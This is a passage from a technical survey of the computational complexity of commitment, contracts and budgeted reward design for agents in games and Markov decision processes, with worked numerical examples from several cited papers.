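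Chance moves make the problem NP-hard by introducing a knapsack problem. Suppose chance selects one of n branches, and in branch i the follower moves first. If it goes left, the leader gets pᵢ and the follower gets 0. If it goes right, the leader gets nothing and either gives the follower wᵢ or fines it 1. Committing to the fine makes the follower go left, so the leader keeps pᵢ, while committing to the gift makes it go right, so she gives up pᵢ. Mixing the two doesn't help her, because the follower still goes either left or right, and she gets either all of pᵢ or none of it. Suppose the follower can also leave the game before the chance move, which gives it a fixed payoff and the leader 0. To keep it in the game, she has to promise enough gifts while giving up as little of her own payoff as possible, which is a form of the knapsack problem.

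A signal removes this obstacle. If the leader tosses a coin and tells the follower the result before it moves, she can keep pᵢ half the time and give wᵢ the other half. The items in the knapsack become divisible, so the best selection is easy to find. In *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) proved that signals make the problem solvable in polynomial time on every tree with chance moves, even if the players sometimes move simultaneously. For games in which the players take turns, the researchers also found an algorithm that needs no signals and approximates the optimum as closely as the leader likes in polynomial time.

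Another difficulty arises when different sequences of moves lead to the same position, as in chess. If the leader must commit to one mixture of moves for each position, however play reached it, the problem is NP-hard even without chance moves. Letchford and Conitzer proved this by a reduction from satisfiability. Aradhye and colleagues showed that a small amount of memory makes the problem solvable in polynomial time again. In their algorithm, a public memory state specifies a recommended move for the follower. If the follower does anything else, the memory switches permanently to a "red flag" state, and the leader punishes the follower for the rest of the game. The number of memory states grows in proportion to the number of positions. With chance moves, the problem is NP-hard even with memory.

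Stochastic games extend MDPs to two players, whose actions together determine the rewards and the next state. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) adapts an existing algorithm, QPACE, to find commitments in these games. Bošanský and colleagues report that the paper also shows the problem is NP-hard when the game never ends and strategies can depend on only a limited history, even if the leader can send signals.

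In a repeated game, the same two players play a game with the same payoff matrix many times. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, let the leader commit to a whole algorithm for playing T rounds. The follower's best response can be hard to compute even when the leader's algorithm is fast, so they construct commitments to which the best response is easy to compute. The leader prescribes a sequence of moves for both players, puts the rounds that are worst for the follower first and the best ones last, and threatens to punish any departure. The follower complies because departing would forfeit the better rounds still to come. The leader's average payoff per round approaches the optimum as T grows. With three players, even approximating the leader's optimal payoff is NP-hard.

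The table lists the results on commitment without payments. In the rows on trees and on positions with several histories, the players take turns unless otherwise noted.

| Game | Polynomial | NP-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, listed payoffs | always | never |
| Follower of unknown type | few types, or few leader actions | many types |
| Three players, listed payoffs | with private signals | without signals |
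| Guards at sites | one site per guard | rounds of three sites |
| Tree without chance moves | always | with simultaneous moves and no signals |
| Tree with chance moves | with signals | without signals |
| Positions with several histories, no chance moves | single actions, or mixtures with memory | mixtures without memory |
| Stochastic games without end | | with limited memory |

The row on three players is part of a wider pattern, since most conclusions of *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* fail with three or more players. Private signals help because the leader can use them to recommend an action to each follower, which lets her choose the probability of each combination of actions. Every follower must prefer to obey its recommendation, and this condition is linear in the probabilities, so a single linear program finds her best commitment.

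### Leaders who can also pay

Employers and governments usually combine rules about their own conduct with payments. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let the leader commit to both a strategy and payments. She can promise any follower a nonnegative payment for each outcome of the game.

If the leader commits to a single action, the payment that secures a given response is easy to compute, since it is the follower's best payoff against that action minus its payoff from the given response. In the two-by-two game, she could commit to Top and pay 1 for Right, but this leaves her with 3, the same as she gets from Bottom without paying. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a game in which payments help, but only when combined with a mixed strategy. The table lists the follower's three options as rows, and each cell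 again gives the leader's payoff first.

| Follower's choice | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The leader can gain only if she plays Bottom and the follower plays Left. Without payments, the follower prefers Right to Left whenever the leader might play Bottom. If the leader always plays Bottom, she has to pay 2 to make Left as good as Middle, which leaves her with no gain. Suppose instead that she plays Top with probability 1/3 and Bottom with probability 2/3, and pays 1 when the outcome is Bottom and Left. The follower then expects 2/3 from each option. If it picks Left, the leader gets −1 with probability 1/3 and 2 − 1 = 1 with probability 2/3, so her expected payoff is 1/3.

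For each setting, Sauerberg and Oesterheld distinguish between leaders who commit to a single action and leaders who may randomize.

| Setting, with payments | Single action | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | polynomial | polynomial |
| Two followers who respond simultaneously | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Three players who commit in turn | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Any number of players, private signals | polynomial | polynomial |
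| Follower of unknown type | hard | hard |
| Leader with several types, one follower | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Leader with several types, any number of followers, private signals | NP-hard | polynomial |

Two followers who respond simultaneously play a game between themselves, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that they settle on the Nash equilibrium best for the leader. Finding the leader's best commitment is then NP-hard even if she has only one action. In their proof, each follower picks a vertex from its own side of a bipartite graph. Both do well if the vertices are adjacent, but each can exploit the other if the other picks any vertex more than 1/k of the time. The equilibria that are good for the leader correspond to k vertices on each side with every possible edge between them, and deciding whether a graph contains such a pattern is NP-complete.

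When three players commit in turn to single actions, the leader can find her best plan by solving one linear program for each outcome. The plan can include a threat to pay the third player an enormous sum to do whatever hurts the second player most if the second player deviates. The second player complies, so the leader never has to pay. The problem becomes NP-hard when the players commit to mixed strategies, and its complexity is open for more than three players who commit to single actions.

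A leader has several types if her payoffs depend on circumstances she will learn only after committing. With K equally likely types, she specifies one action for each. In the hardness proof, her actions are the vertices of a graph, and the follower can harm her through any edge that none of her chosen vertices touches. To get a positive payoff, she needs K vertices that together touch every edge, which is a vertex cover problem. If she may randomize over actions for each type, the problem can be solved with one linear program per follower response.

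Payments make the biggest difference when the follower's type is unknown. A leader who commits to a single action without payments can find the best one by computing how every type responds to each. Once she can pay, the problem is hard even if she has only one action, because choosing payments then amounts to pricing goods for a buyer with unknown tastes. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's reduction, each of the follower's actions corresponds to an item for sale, and the follower wants at most one item. Each action earns the leader a large amount Z and costs the follower Z minus the item's value. If she pays Z − r for the action, she keeps r and the follower nets the item's value minus r, as if she had sold the item at price r.

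Suppose a shop sells items A and B. One type of buyer would pay up to 10 for either, while another would pay up to 4 for B and doesn't want A. The two types are equally likely. If B costs 4 and A costs more, both types buy B and the shop earns 4 per buyer. If both items cost 10, only the first type buys, and the shop earns an average of 5 per buyer, the most it can earn at any prices. With many items and types, the shop has to decide which types to give up. Sauerberg and Oesterheld cite a theorem by Patrick Briest that rules out polynomial-time approximation within some fixed power of the input size, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP in subexponential time. Their own hardness result for unknown types rests on the same assumption, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

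### Paying for results when effort is hidden

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's model, the leader can see what the follower does. In the classic model of contract theory, the designer sees only a result that depends partly on luck, and she must base payments on it. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the designer and the agent chooses among three levels of effort.

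| Effort | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| High | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 |

A contract is a list of nonnegative payments, one for each result. The designer again solves one linear program per action, this time to find the lowest expected payment that makes the action a best response. High effort yields results worth 6 on average. To make the agent prefer it to moderate effort, she has to pay at least 3 more for a result of 7 than for a result of 1. The cheapest way is to pay 3 for a 7 and nothing otherwise, so she pays 2.5 on average and keeps 3.5. Moderate effort yields 4 on average and requires an expected payment of 1, which would leave her 3, so she does better with high effort. If she could observe effort, she would have to pay only 2 for high effort and would keep 4.

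No contract can induce an action if a random mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of results at a lower expected cost to the agent, because the agent will always prefer one of those other actions. The linear program for such an action has no solution.

Simpler contracts are easier to understand but can earn the designer much less. A linear contract gives the agent a fixed share of the designer's reward. In the example, the best share is either a quarter or a half, and both leave the designer with 3. When the agent has n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one.

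Even this one-shot problem is hard when the agent may be one of several types. *Hiring for An Uncertain Task* (Castiglioni and Chen, 2024) reviews proofs that finding the best single contract is NP-hard, as is finding the best menu of contracts from which each type picks its favorite. For a single contract, even getting within some constant factor of the optimum is NP-hard. The problem is at least as hard when the agent acts in an MDP, since a single decision is the simplest MDP.

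Castiglioni and Chen study a designer who also has private information about the task and decides how much of it to reveal. The best single contract is hard to approximate in their model too. But if the designer uses only linear contracts, she can get within any ε of the best linear contract in polynomial time, because she only needs to try about 1/ε different shares.

### Agents that nearly optimize

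The best contract in the example leaves the agent indifferent between high and moderate effort, with a net payoff of ½ from either. If the agent chooses moderate effort, the designer gets 2.5 instead of 3.5. Even without a tie, a small error could lead the agent to choose moderate effort, as in the ticket example.

*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that may take any action whose payoff is within δ of the best. The designer assumes it will take the one that is worst for her. She can protect herself by starting from the ordinary best contract and giving the agent a share of her remaining profit. If she gives it a tenth in the example, she pays 0.1 for a result of 1 and 3.4 for a result of 7, and keeps 3.15 on average. The agent then nets 0.85 from high effort and 0.75 from moderate effort, so it still chooses high effort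 for δ up to 0.1.

The same device bounds the designer's loss in general. Suppose rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, and the designer hands over a share s of her profit. If an action would reduce her profit by more than δ/s under the original contract, it now leaves the agent more than δ below his best payoff, so he avoids it. She loses at most s through the transfer and at most δ/s through the agent's errors. With s = √δ, her total loss is at most 2√δ − δ, which is Bacchiocchi and colleagues' bound. For δ = 0.01, this is 0.19. They also show that no better bound of this kind is possible, since some contracts with many actions come arbitrarily close to that loss.

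Bacchiocchi and colleagues can also compute the best robust contract exactly in polynomial time. Their algorithm fixes two actions at a time: the agent's exact best response and the near-best response that is worst for the designer. Every other action must then either give the agent at least δ less than the best response or be no worse for the designer than the fixed near-best response. With n actions, trying every combination of these alternatives could take about 2ⁿ linear programs. But lowering an action's expected payment makes it less attractive to the agent and more profitable for the designer, so both alternatives are upper limits on that payment, and only the looser limit matters. Which limit is looser depends on whether the action's total value to the two parties exceeds a threshold shared by all actions. When the actions are ranked by total value, the threshold can fall in only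 n + 1 places, and one linear program handles each.

This argument does not work for a leader in a Stackelberg game without payments, because her mixture changes the total value of each response as well as how the players divide it. Bacchiocchi and colleagues contrast their result with 2023 work by Gan and others on robust commitments, which allow for a follower who may err by a small fixed amount. Gan and others proved that computing a nearly optimal robust commitment is NP-hard if the running time must be polynomial in both the size of the game and the desired precision. For a fixed precision, they found an algorithm that takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n) steps. If the follower optimizes exactly, the leader can find her best commitment by solving one linear program per response. The loss from robustness also depends on how strongly the leader can make the follower prefer each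 response, whereas the bound for contracts holds regardless.

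## Rewarding an agent in a Markov decision process under a budget

A one-shot contract rewards a single choice, but teachers and employers usually want to influence a series of choices, each of which affects what the agent can do next. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the designer can attach a bonus to a single state or action, but the agent weighs it as part of a whole plan, including whatever it must give up to earn the bonus.

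Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, call this problem policy teaching. One of their examples is a teacher with a limited number of gold stars who wants a student to study effectively. The agent already earns a reward in each state, and the designer may add to that reward but not reduce it. The expected discounted total of the rewards she adds, under the policy the agent adopts in response, must stay within a budget.

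If the designer wants to induce one particular policy, a linear program can find incentives that do so within the budget or show that none exist. For a given policy, both the agent's expected reward from each state and the designer's expected spending are linear in the incentives. In an MDP, an agent that cannot gain by changing its action in any single state cannot gain by changing its actions in several states. The program therefore needs only one condition per state and action, even though the number of alternative policies is exponential. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) studies this version of the problem, which is a case of inverse optimization.

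But a teacher may be happy with any of several study methods, and she does not know which is the best one her budget lets her encourage. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion policies, far too many to solve a linear program for each. Zhang and Parkes proved that finding the best policy within the budget is NP-hard. They also wrote the problem as a mixed integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent takes each action in each state.

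### Which branches to buy

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, limit the bonuses that the designer offers instead of the payments she expects to make. The process lasts a fixed number of steps, H. If b(s, a) is the bonus for taking action a in state s, the designer's problem is:

The principal chooses bonuses b(s, a) ≥ 0 to maximize her expected reward under the policy π, where π maximizes the agent's expected reward plus bonuses. The sum of b(s, a) over all states and actions can be at most B.

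The agent breaks ties in her favor, as in the optimistic version of other bilevel problems.

Suppose the agent enters one of three branches with equal probability. On each branch, it can go right, which gives the agent and the designer nothing, or left, which gives the agent a negative reward and the designer a positive one. The designer's budget is 0.5.

| Branch | Agent's cost of going left | Designer's value |
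|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agent goes left on a branch only if the bonus there is at least the branch's cost. If the designer funds the most valuable branch first, she spends 0.4 on branch 3. The remaining 0.1 is too little for either of the others, so her expected reward is 0.6/3 = 0.2. If she funds branches 1 and 2 instead, she spends the full budget of 0.5 and her expected reward is (0.3 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.233, which is the optimum.

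This is a knapsack problem, with the bonus needed to sway the agent at each branch as a weight, the branch's value to the designer as a profit, and the budget as the capacity. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that reward design under a budget is NP-hard by turning any knapsack problem into a reward design problem. The agent in the proof only compares two numbers, so the designer can immediately predict its response to any bonuses, but it is hard for her to choose which branches to spend the budget on.

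The answer depends on how she measures her spending. If she offers enough on all three branches, her offers total 0.9, but she pays only on the branch that chance selects, so she expects to pay 0.3. A limit of 0.5 on expected spending, the kind Zhang and Parkes use, would let her buy all three branches and get an expected value of 0.433. Limiting expected spending does not make the problem easy in general, because a limit of 0.5/3 would give exactly the same knapsack problem. Zhang and Parkes's hardness proof also uses a knapsack problem, but without chance moves. Their agent passes the items one after another and takes or leaves each.

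The hardness depends on the budget. Suppose the designer has no budget limit but subtracts the bonuses she pays from her own reward. For each action in the policy she wants, she can offer a bonus equal to what the agent would lose by taking it. The agent then gets exactly what it would have had without bonuses, and it can never get less because bonuses are never negative. The designer keeps the rest of their combined reward, so she should pick the policy that maximizes that total, which she can find by solving an ordinary MDP. In the example, she would buy all three branches for an average net gain of (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.133. Zhang and Parkes left this case open for their model, in which incentives attach to states rather than actions.

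### Thresholds and rounding

As in the ticket example, the designer's result jumps at a threshold. A bonus of 0.39 on branch 3 earns her nothing, while a bonus of 0.4 earns her 0.2. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that such jumps make conventional methods for bilevel problems unhelpful. The best set of branches also changes abruptly with the budget. With a budget of 0.4 she should reward branch 3, with 0.5 branches 1 and 2 instead, and with 0.6 branches 1 and 3.

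The knapsack problem is easy when its numbers are small, which suggests restricting the bonuses to multiples of some small unit. The designer has to round each bonus up, because a bonus rounded down falls below the agent's threshold and achieves nothing. Rounding up takes slightly more money, so the guarantee for an approximation algorithm compares her result with the best she could do on a smaller budget. For example, the algorithm might spend up to 1 percent more than B and earn at least as much as the best scheme that costs B.

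Ben-Porat and colleagues also consider an agent that will give up a small amount of its own reward to benefit the designer, who can then round the bonuses down and stay within the budget B. This assumption is generous, the opposite of the one Bacchiocchi and colleagues made for contracts.

### Trees with chance moves

STAR, the first of Ben-Porat and colleagues' two algorithms, applies to stochastic trees, in which an action can lead at random to any of several states but each state can be reached from only one other. The three-branch example is a small tree of this kind. Because any of several branches might occur, the designer has to divide her budget among them. The problem would be easy if each action led to only one state, because every policy would then lead to a single leaf and she could compare the leaves one by one.

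Ben-Porat and colleagues showed that if every bonus is as small as possible, the bonus needed to change the agent's choice in one state does not depend on the bonuses further along, even though larger ones would make the options leading to them more attractive. Suppose an agent at a junction prefers right to left by 0.3. If it goes left, it later chooses between X and Y and prefers X by 0.2. A designer who wants it to go left and then choose Y can offer 0.2 for Y. This only compensates the agent for giving up X, so going left is worth the same to it as before, and the bonus needed at the junction is still 0.3.

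STAR can therefore compute in advance the extra reward needed to make the agent choose each action, then work backward from the leaves. For each state and each multiple of the unit up to the budget, it computes the most the designer can earn from that point on. In the three-branch example, the unit is 0.1 and STAR adds one branch at a time. The table lists the highest total value the designer can obtain, and dividing this by 3 gives her expected reward.

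| Budget | Branch 1 only | Branches 1 and 2 | All three branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Each entry in the last column is the larger of two values. If the designer leaves branch 3 alone, she gets the value in the column to the left. If she spends 0.4 on branch 3, she gets 0.6 plus the value that branches 1 and 2 yield with the remaining budget. With a budget of 0.5, these values are 0.7 and 0.6, so she leaves branch 3 alone.

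For a tree with |S| states, |A| actions and at most k possible next states from each state, STAR earns at least the optimum for budget B while spending at most (1 + α)B, for any α > 0 the designer chooses. Its running time is proportional to |A|·|S|·k·(|S|/α)³. With 100 states, two actions, k = 2 and α = 0.1, this product is about 4 × 10¹¹, which a computer can manage. But the running time grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so a tree with ten times as many states takes 10,000 times as long.

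### Processes without chance

STAR does not work if different routes can lead to the same state, because that state would get a separate share of the budget for each route. The second algorithm, DFAR, allows such routes but not random transitions. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-hard in this case, by a reduction from finding the shortest path through a network when the path's total weight must stay under a limit.

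Without chance moves, a policy amounts to a single route. The designer can induce a route if and only if the agent's own reward on it is at most the budget B below its reward on its favorite route. In an example from the paper, the agent's favorite route gives it 8 and the designer 2. A second route gives them 7 and 3.5, and a third gives them 6 and 5. With a budget of 1, the designer can induce the second route by adding a bonus of 1 to it. She needs a budget of 2 to induce the third.

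This test fails when there are chance moves. In the three-branch example, always going left lowers the agent's reward by only 0.3 on average, which is below the budget of 0.5. But the bonuses must total 0.9, because the designer has to offer one on each branch even though the agent collects only one of them.

DFAR works backward from the end of the process. For each state, it lists the pairs of rewards that the agent and the designer could get from there, and deletes any pair if another is at least as good for both. If all rewards are multiples of ε, each list contains at most about 2H/ε pairs, even though the number of routes can grow exponentially with H. At the starting state, the algorithm discards the pairs that fail the budget test and picks the best remaining one for the designer. If the process contains loops, Ben-Porat and colleagues first make a separate copy of each state for each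 time step, so a bonus can depend on the time as well as the state.

The algorithm finds an exact optimum if the rewards are multiples of ε. Otherwise it rounds them, and a designer with a budget of B + Hε is guaranteed a result at most Hε below the optimum for budget B. The number of steps is proportional to |S|·|A|·(H²/ε)·log(|A|H/ε). For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 50 time steps and ε = 0.01, this is a few tens of billions, whereas there could be 10⁵⁰ routes. The extra budget and the maximum loss are each 0.5, compared with a total reward of up to 50 if each step earns at most 1.

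Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random processes with five steps and ten actions per state, small enough to check all 100,000 routes in each. DFAR's average result always lay between the guarantee and the true optimum. The rewards were independent random numbers, so the tests provide little evidence about cases in which the designer's and the agent's interests systematically conflict.

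### Agents with unknown motives

Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, remove the budget and no longer assume that the designer knows exactly what the agent wants. Their example is an online retailer that offers a customer a series of discounts. The customer belongs to one of finitely many types, each with its own reward function, and the retailer knows the possible types but not which one the customer is. The designer wants the agent to reach a target, such as owning a certain group of products, with the highest possible probability whatever its type. Among the plans that achieve this, she wants the one with the lowest expected cost for the most expensive type. She pays an incentive only if the agent takes the action it is attached to.

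Savas and colleagues assume that the agent is myopic, meaning that at each step it picks the action with the highest immediate reward, including any incentive. If the designer knows the agent's rewards, the problem is easy. To induce an action, she must offer the difference between the agent's best immediate reward in that state and its reward from the action, plus a small margin to break ties. She can then use two linear programs to solve an MDP of her own, in which she pays these incentives and looks for the cheapest way to reach the target with the highest possible probability. There is no knapsack problem because she has no budget to divide, and she never has to weigh a lower chance of success against a lower cost.

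When the designer doesn't know the agent's type, she may save money by adapting her offers to its past behavior. Suppose an agent must take three steps to reach a target, and goes home for good if it declines any of them. For the first step, it can take either a red or a blue road. The table lists the smallest payment that each type needs, ignoring the small margins.

| Step | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
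| First, by the red road | 1 | 2 |
| First, by the blue road | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 1 |

A cautious designer can pick the red road and pay the most that any type would require at each step, which costs 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. Savas and colleagues note that such a plan is always quick to compute. If she instead offers 1 on each road, type 1 takes the red road and type 2 takes the blue one, and the total falls to 7. The choice of road also reveals the type, so she can adapt her later offers and pay 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 to type 1 or 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 to type 2.

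Savas and colleagues proved how hard it is to find the best plan of each kind:

| Designer's knowledge and options | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Known type | polynomial |
| Unknown type, offers that adapt to past behavior | PSPACE-hard |
| Unknown type, fixed offers | NP-complete |
| Unknown type, fixed offers on one action per state | NP-complete |
| Unknown type, but one type dominates the others | polynomial |

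An adaptive plan must specify what to offer after every possible series of responses, and the number of these series grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof of PSPACE-hardness starts from logical formulas in which "there is" and "for every" alternate many times. It closely follows an earlier proof about partially observable MDPs, in which a controller must act without seeing the current state. Here the designer cannot see the agent's type, and she uses her offers both to move the agent and to find out what it wants.

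With fixed offers, the designer needs only one list of incentives. She can check its cost quickly by working out how each type would respond, so the problem is in NP. A reduction from a version of the traveling salesman problem shows that it is NP-complete even without chance moves. If she may reward only one action in each state, the problem is NP-complete even when each type values an action the same in every state.

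One type dominates the others if it needs at least as large a payment as every other type for each action in each state. The designer can then plan as if the agent were of that type, because the payments that persuade it also persuade the rest. In the example, type 2 would dominate if it needed 2 for the red road, 3 for the blue road and 3 for each later step. The cautious plan would then be optimal, since persuading type 2 alone would cost her 8.

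The adaptive problem is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᵖ, even though a myopic agent is easier to predict than one that solves integer programs. It is this hard because the designer has to plan for everything she might learn.

Savas and colleagues acknowledge that the myopic model is restrictive and say they chose it mainly to keep the notation simple. In an appendix, they show that agents that plan a finite number of steps ahead are computationally no easier to steer, and they explain how to apply their solution methods to these agents.

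An offer that works on a shortsighted agent can fail on a farsighted one. In the example with three steps, a farsighted agent of type 1 could pretend to be type 2 by taking the blue road, which costs it 2 and pays 1. The designer would then offer it 3 for the second step, which costs it only 1. The agent could decline the third step and keep a net gain of 1, and the designer would have paid 4 without reaching the target. Honest behavior would have earned the agent only the small margins.

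Zhang and Parkes make a similar assumption in their method for learning an agent's unknown reward function. Their agent can plan ahead within each round of offers, but it does not consider how its behavior will affect the offers in later rounds. The designer guesses a reward function consistent with the agent's behavior so far, and offers incentives that should induce a better policy if the guess is right. If the agent does something else, she rules out the guess and every other reward function that conflicts with the new behavior. She keeps the best incentives she has found and continues until no remaining reward function would allow a significant improvement. Zhang and Parkes proved that the number of rounds is bounded, and in their experiments, with up to 20 states and 5 actions, the method needed very few.

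### Hidden actions

In all these models, the designer sees the agent's actions. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies an MDP in which the designer sees only the resulting states, as in the one-shot contracts where effort is hidden. She knows the agent's costs, and the agent plans ahead to the end of the process. At each step, she offers a nonnegative payment for each possible next state. The payments are subtracted from her own reward, and she has no overall budget.

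The paper's example works like a contract with two jobs. The first job costs the agent 1/4 and is worth 1 to the designer, who can tell from the next state whether the agent did it. The second job follows whether or not the agent did the first. Careful work on it costs the agent 1/2 and always succeeds, while casual work costs 1/8 and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 2 to the designer. The agent can also do nothing, at no cost.

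Suppose the payment for the second job cannot depend on what happened in the first. If the designer pays p for a success, the agent nets p − 1/2 from careful work and p/2 − 1/8 from casual work. To secure careful work, she has to pay at least 3/4. Paying exactly 3/4 leaves her with 5/4 and the agent with 1/4. She also has to pay 1/4 for the first job, leaving her with 3/4 from that job and 2 in total.

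She can do better by paying nothing for the first job and 3/4 for success in the second, provided the agent did the first. The total payment of 3/4 exactly covers the agent's costs, so it is willing to do both jobs, and she gets 3 − 3/4 = 9/4. She had to leave the agent a surplus of 1/4 on the second job because she could not see its effort, and that surplus now covers the cost of the first. No scheme can do better, even if she could see every action, because the agent needs 3/4 to cover its costs.

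This scheme relies on a threat not to pay for the second job if the agent skips the first. The designer would gain 5/4 by paying at that point, so she has to commit to the whole scheme in advance. Bollini and colleagues contrast this with other work from 2024 that rules out such threats by requiring the designer's offers to be optimal at every point. In those models, payments need not depend on history.

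Payments under a history-free rule may depend on the current state and the time step, but not on how the agent got there. A designer who can commit but uses only such rules earns less than she could with history-dependent rules, and she also faces a harder computation. Bollini and colleagues proved that finding a history-free rule within some constant factor of the best one is NP-hard.

The proof is a reduction from vertex cover. The agent usually starts at a random edge of a graph and can move to either endpoint at a cost of 1/4. There it faces a job like the second one in the example, except that success is worth 1 to the designer. A payment of 3/4 for success leaves the agent a surplus of 1/4, which covers the cost of moving. The designer therefore gets the most from an edge only if at least one of its endpoints offers this high payment. But sometimes the agent starts at a random vertex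 and has no moving cost to recover. In that case, the designer would earn 1/8 more by paying only 1/4, which induces casual work. She therefore wants the smallest set of high-payment vertices that touches every edge, which is a minimum vertex cover. A rule that depends on how the agent arrived avoids this conflict by paying 3/4 after a move from an edge and 1/4 otherwise.

### Replacing the history with a promise

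A rule that depends on the whole history could need an exponentially long description. Bollini and colleagues avoid this by recording only the state, the time step and one number, which they call a promise. The promise is the total the agent can expect to earn from then on, net of its costs, if it follows the designer's recommendations.

In the contracting example, the promise starts at 0 and rises to 1/4 only if the agent does the first job. When the second job begins, the designer needs to know only the promise. She offers 3/4 for a success if the promise is 1/4, and nothing if it is 0.

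In general, the designer reaches a state with some promise to keep. She recommends an action, possibly at random, and sets a payment and a new promise for each possible next state. If the agent follows her recommendation, the payment plus the new promise, minus the cost of the action, must equal the old promise on average. No other action may give the agent more. These conditions involve only the current step, because the new promises account for everything later. The designer can therefore work backward from the last step and compute, for each state and promise, the most she can earn.

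The designer can treat all histories that lead to the same number alike because she knows the agent's costs. If she did not know the agent's type, a future payment scheme could be worth a different amount to each type, and the history would also contain evidence about which type she faces. This is why being able to adapt to the history does not make the problem that Savas and colleagues study easy.

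Since a promise can be any real number in a range, the algorithm considers only multiples of a small unit. The designer then keeps her promises only approximately, and the agent may gain up to ε by ignoring a recommendation. To correct this, she gives the agent a share √ε of her remaining profit at each step, as in Bacchiocchi and colleagues' robust contracts. The agent may still deviate from the recommendations, but when it best-responds exactly, the designer's profit is now at most (H + 1)√ε below the optimum. A final pass updates the recommendations to match what the agent will do.

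The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε, but the number of promises it considers can be large. For example, in a process with three steps where no payment exceeds 1, the designer needs ε = 0.000625 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. The algorithm then considers about 173,000 possible promises for each state at each step.

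## Forbidding actions in a Markov decision process at least cost

A designer may not mind how the agent earns its reward as long as it avoids certain actions. For example, she might let a delivery robot choose any route that stays away from the edge of the loading dock. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer who lists the forbidden actions in each state and then changes the agent's rewards as little as possible so that it avoids them.

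A state's visiting frequency measures how much time a policy spends in it. Being in the state at step t counts (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), where γ is the discount factor, and the frequencies of all states add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, a state the agent visits only at the first step has a frequency of 0.1, and one it visits only at the fifth step has a frequency of about 0.066. A policy's score is its average reward weighted by these frequencies. A policy is admissible if it takes no forbidden action in any state it visits with positive frequency.

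The designer does not assume that the agent optimizes exactly. It may adopt any deterministic policy that scores less than ε below the best one, where ε is a positive margin, so all of these policies must be admissible. The cost of changing the original rewards R₀ to R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, written ‖R − R₀‖. The designer's problem is:

The designer chooses a reward function R to minimize ‖R − R₀‖ − λ·(the score of the agent's policy under R₀), subject to the constraint that every policy that scores less than ε below the best under R is admissible.

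The weight λ ≥ 0 measures how much she cares about the agent's performance on the original task. If several policies are near-optimal, she plans for the one that is worst for her.

The support worker with three ways of closing tickets is a one-state example. The rewards are 10 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C, and the state's visiting frequency is 1. The designer forbids A and B and requires a margin ε of 0.3. Using only penalties, the designer has to lower A and B to 7.7, at a cost of √(2.3² + 1.3²), or about 2.64. Lowering both to 8.9 and raising C to 9.2 costs only √(1.1² + 0.1² + 1.2²), or about 1.63. A lead of exactly ε is enough, so an optimal design exists whenever some policy is admissible. The pessimistic version without a margin did not guarantee this.

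### When the size of the change does not matter

If the designer can change the rewards as much as she likes, the problem is easy. She subtracts the same penalty P from every forbidden action. Let R_max be the largest absolute value of any original reward, and let μ_min be the smallest positive frequency with which any deterministic policy visits any state. Provided that an admissible policy exists:

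1. An admissible policy pays no penalties, so it scores at least −R_max.
2. An inadmissible policy pays P in a state that it visits with frequency at least μ_min, so it scores at most R_max − μ_min·P.
3. If P is above (2R_max + ε)/μ_min, every inadmissible policy scores more than ε below every admissible one.

With R_max = 1, ε = 0.1 and μ_min = 0.01, any penalty above 210 is enough. The designer needs only a lower bound on μ_min. If a policy can reach a state, it has a positive chance of doing so within |S| − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of states. In a process with 20 states, one starting state, deterministic transitions and γ = 0.9, μ_min is therefore at least 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.0135, and a penalty of 156 is enough.

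She can also quickly check whether an admissible policy exists. She deletes all forbidden actions, then repeatedly deletes any state with no actions left and any action that might lead to a deleted state. An admissible policy exists if and only if every possible starting state survives. So if she has a complete list of the forbidden actions and the agent can avoid them, she can find effective penalties in polynomial time.

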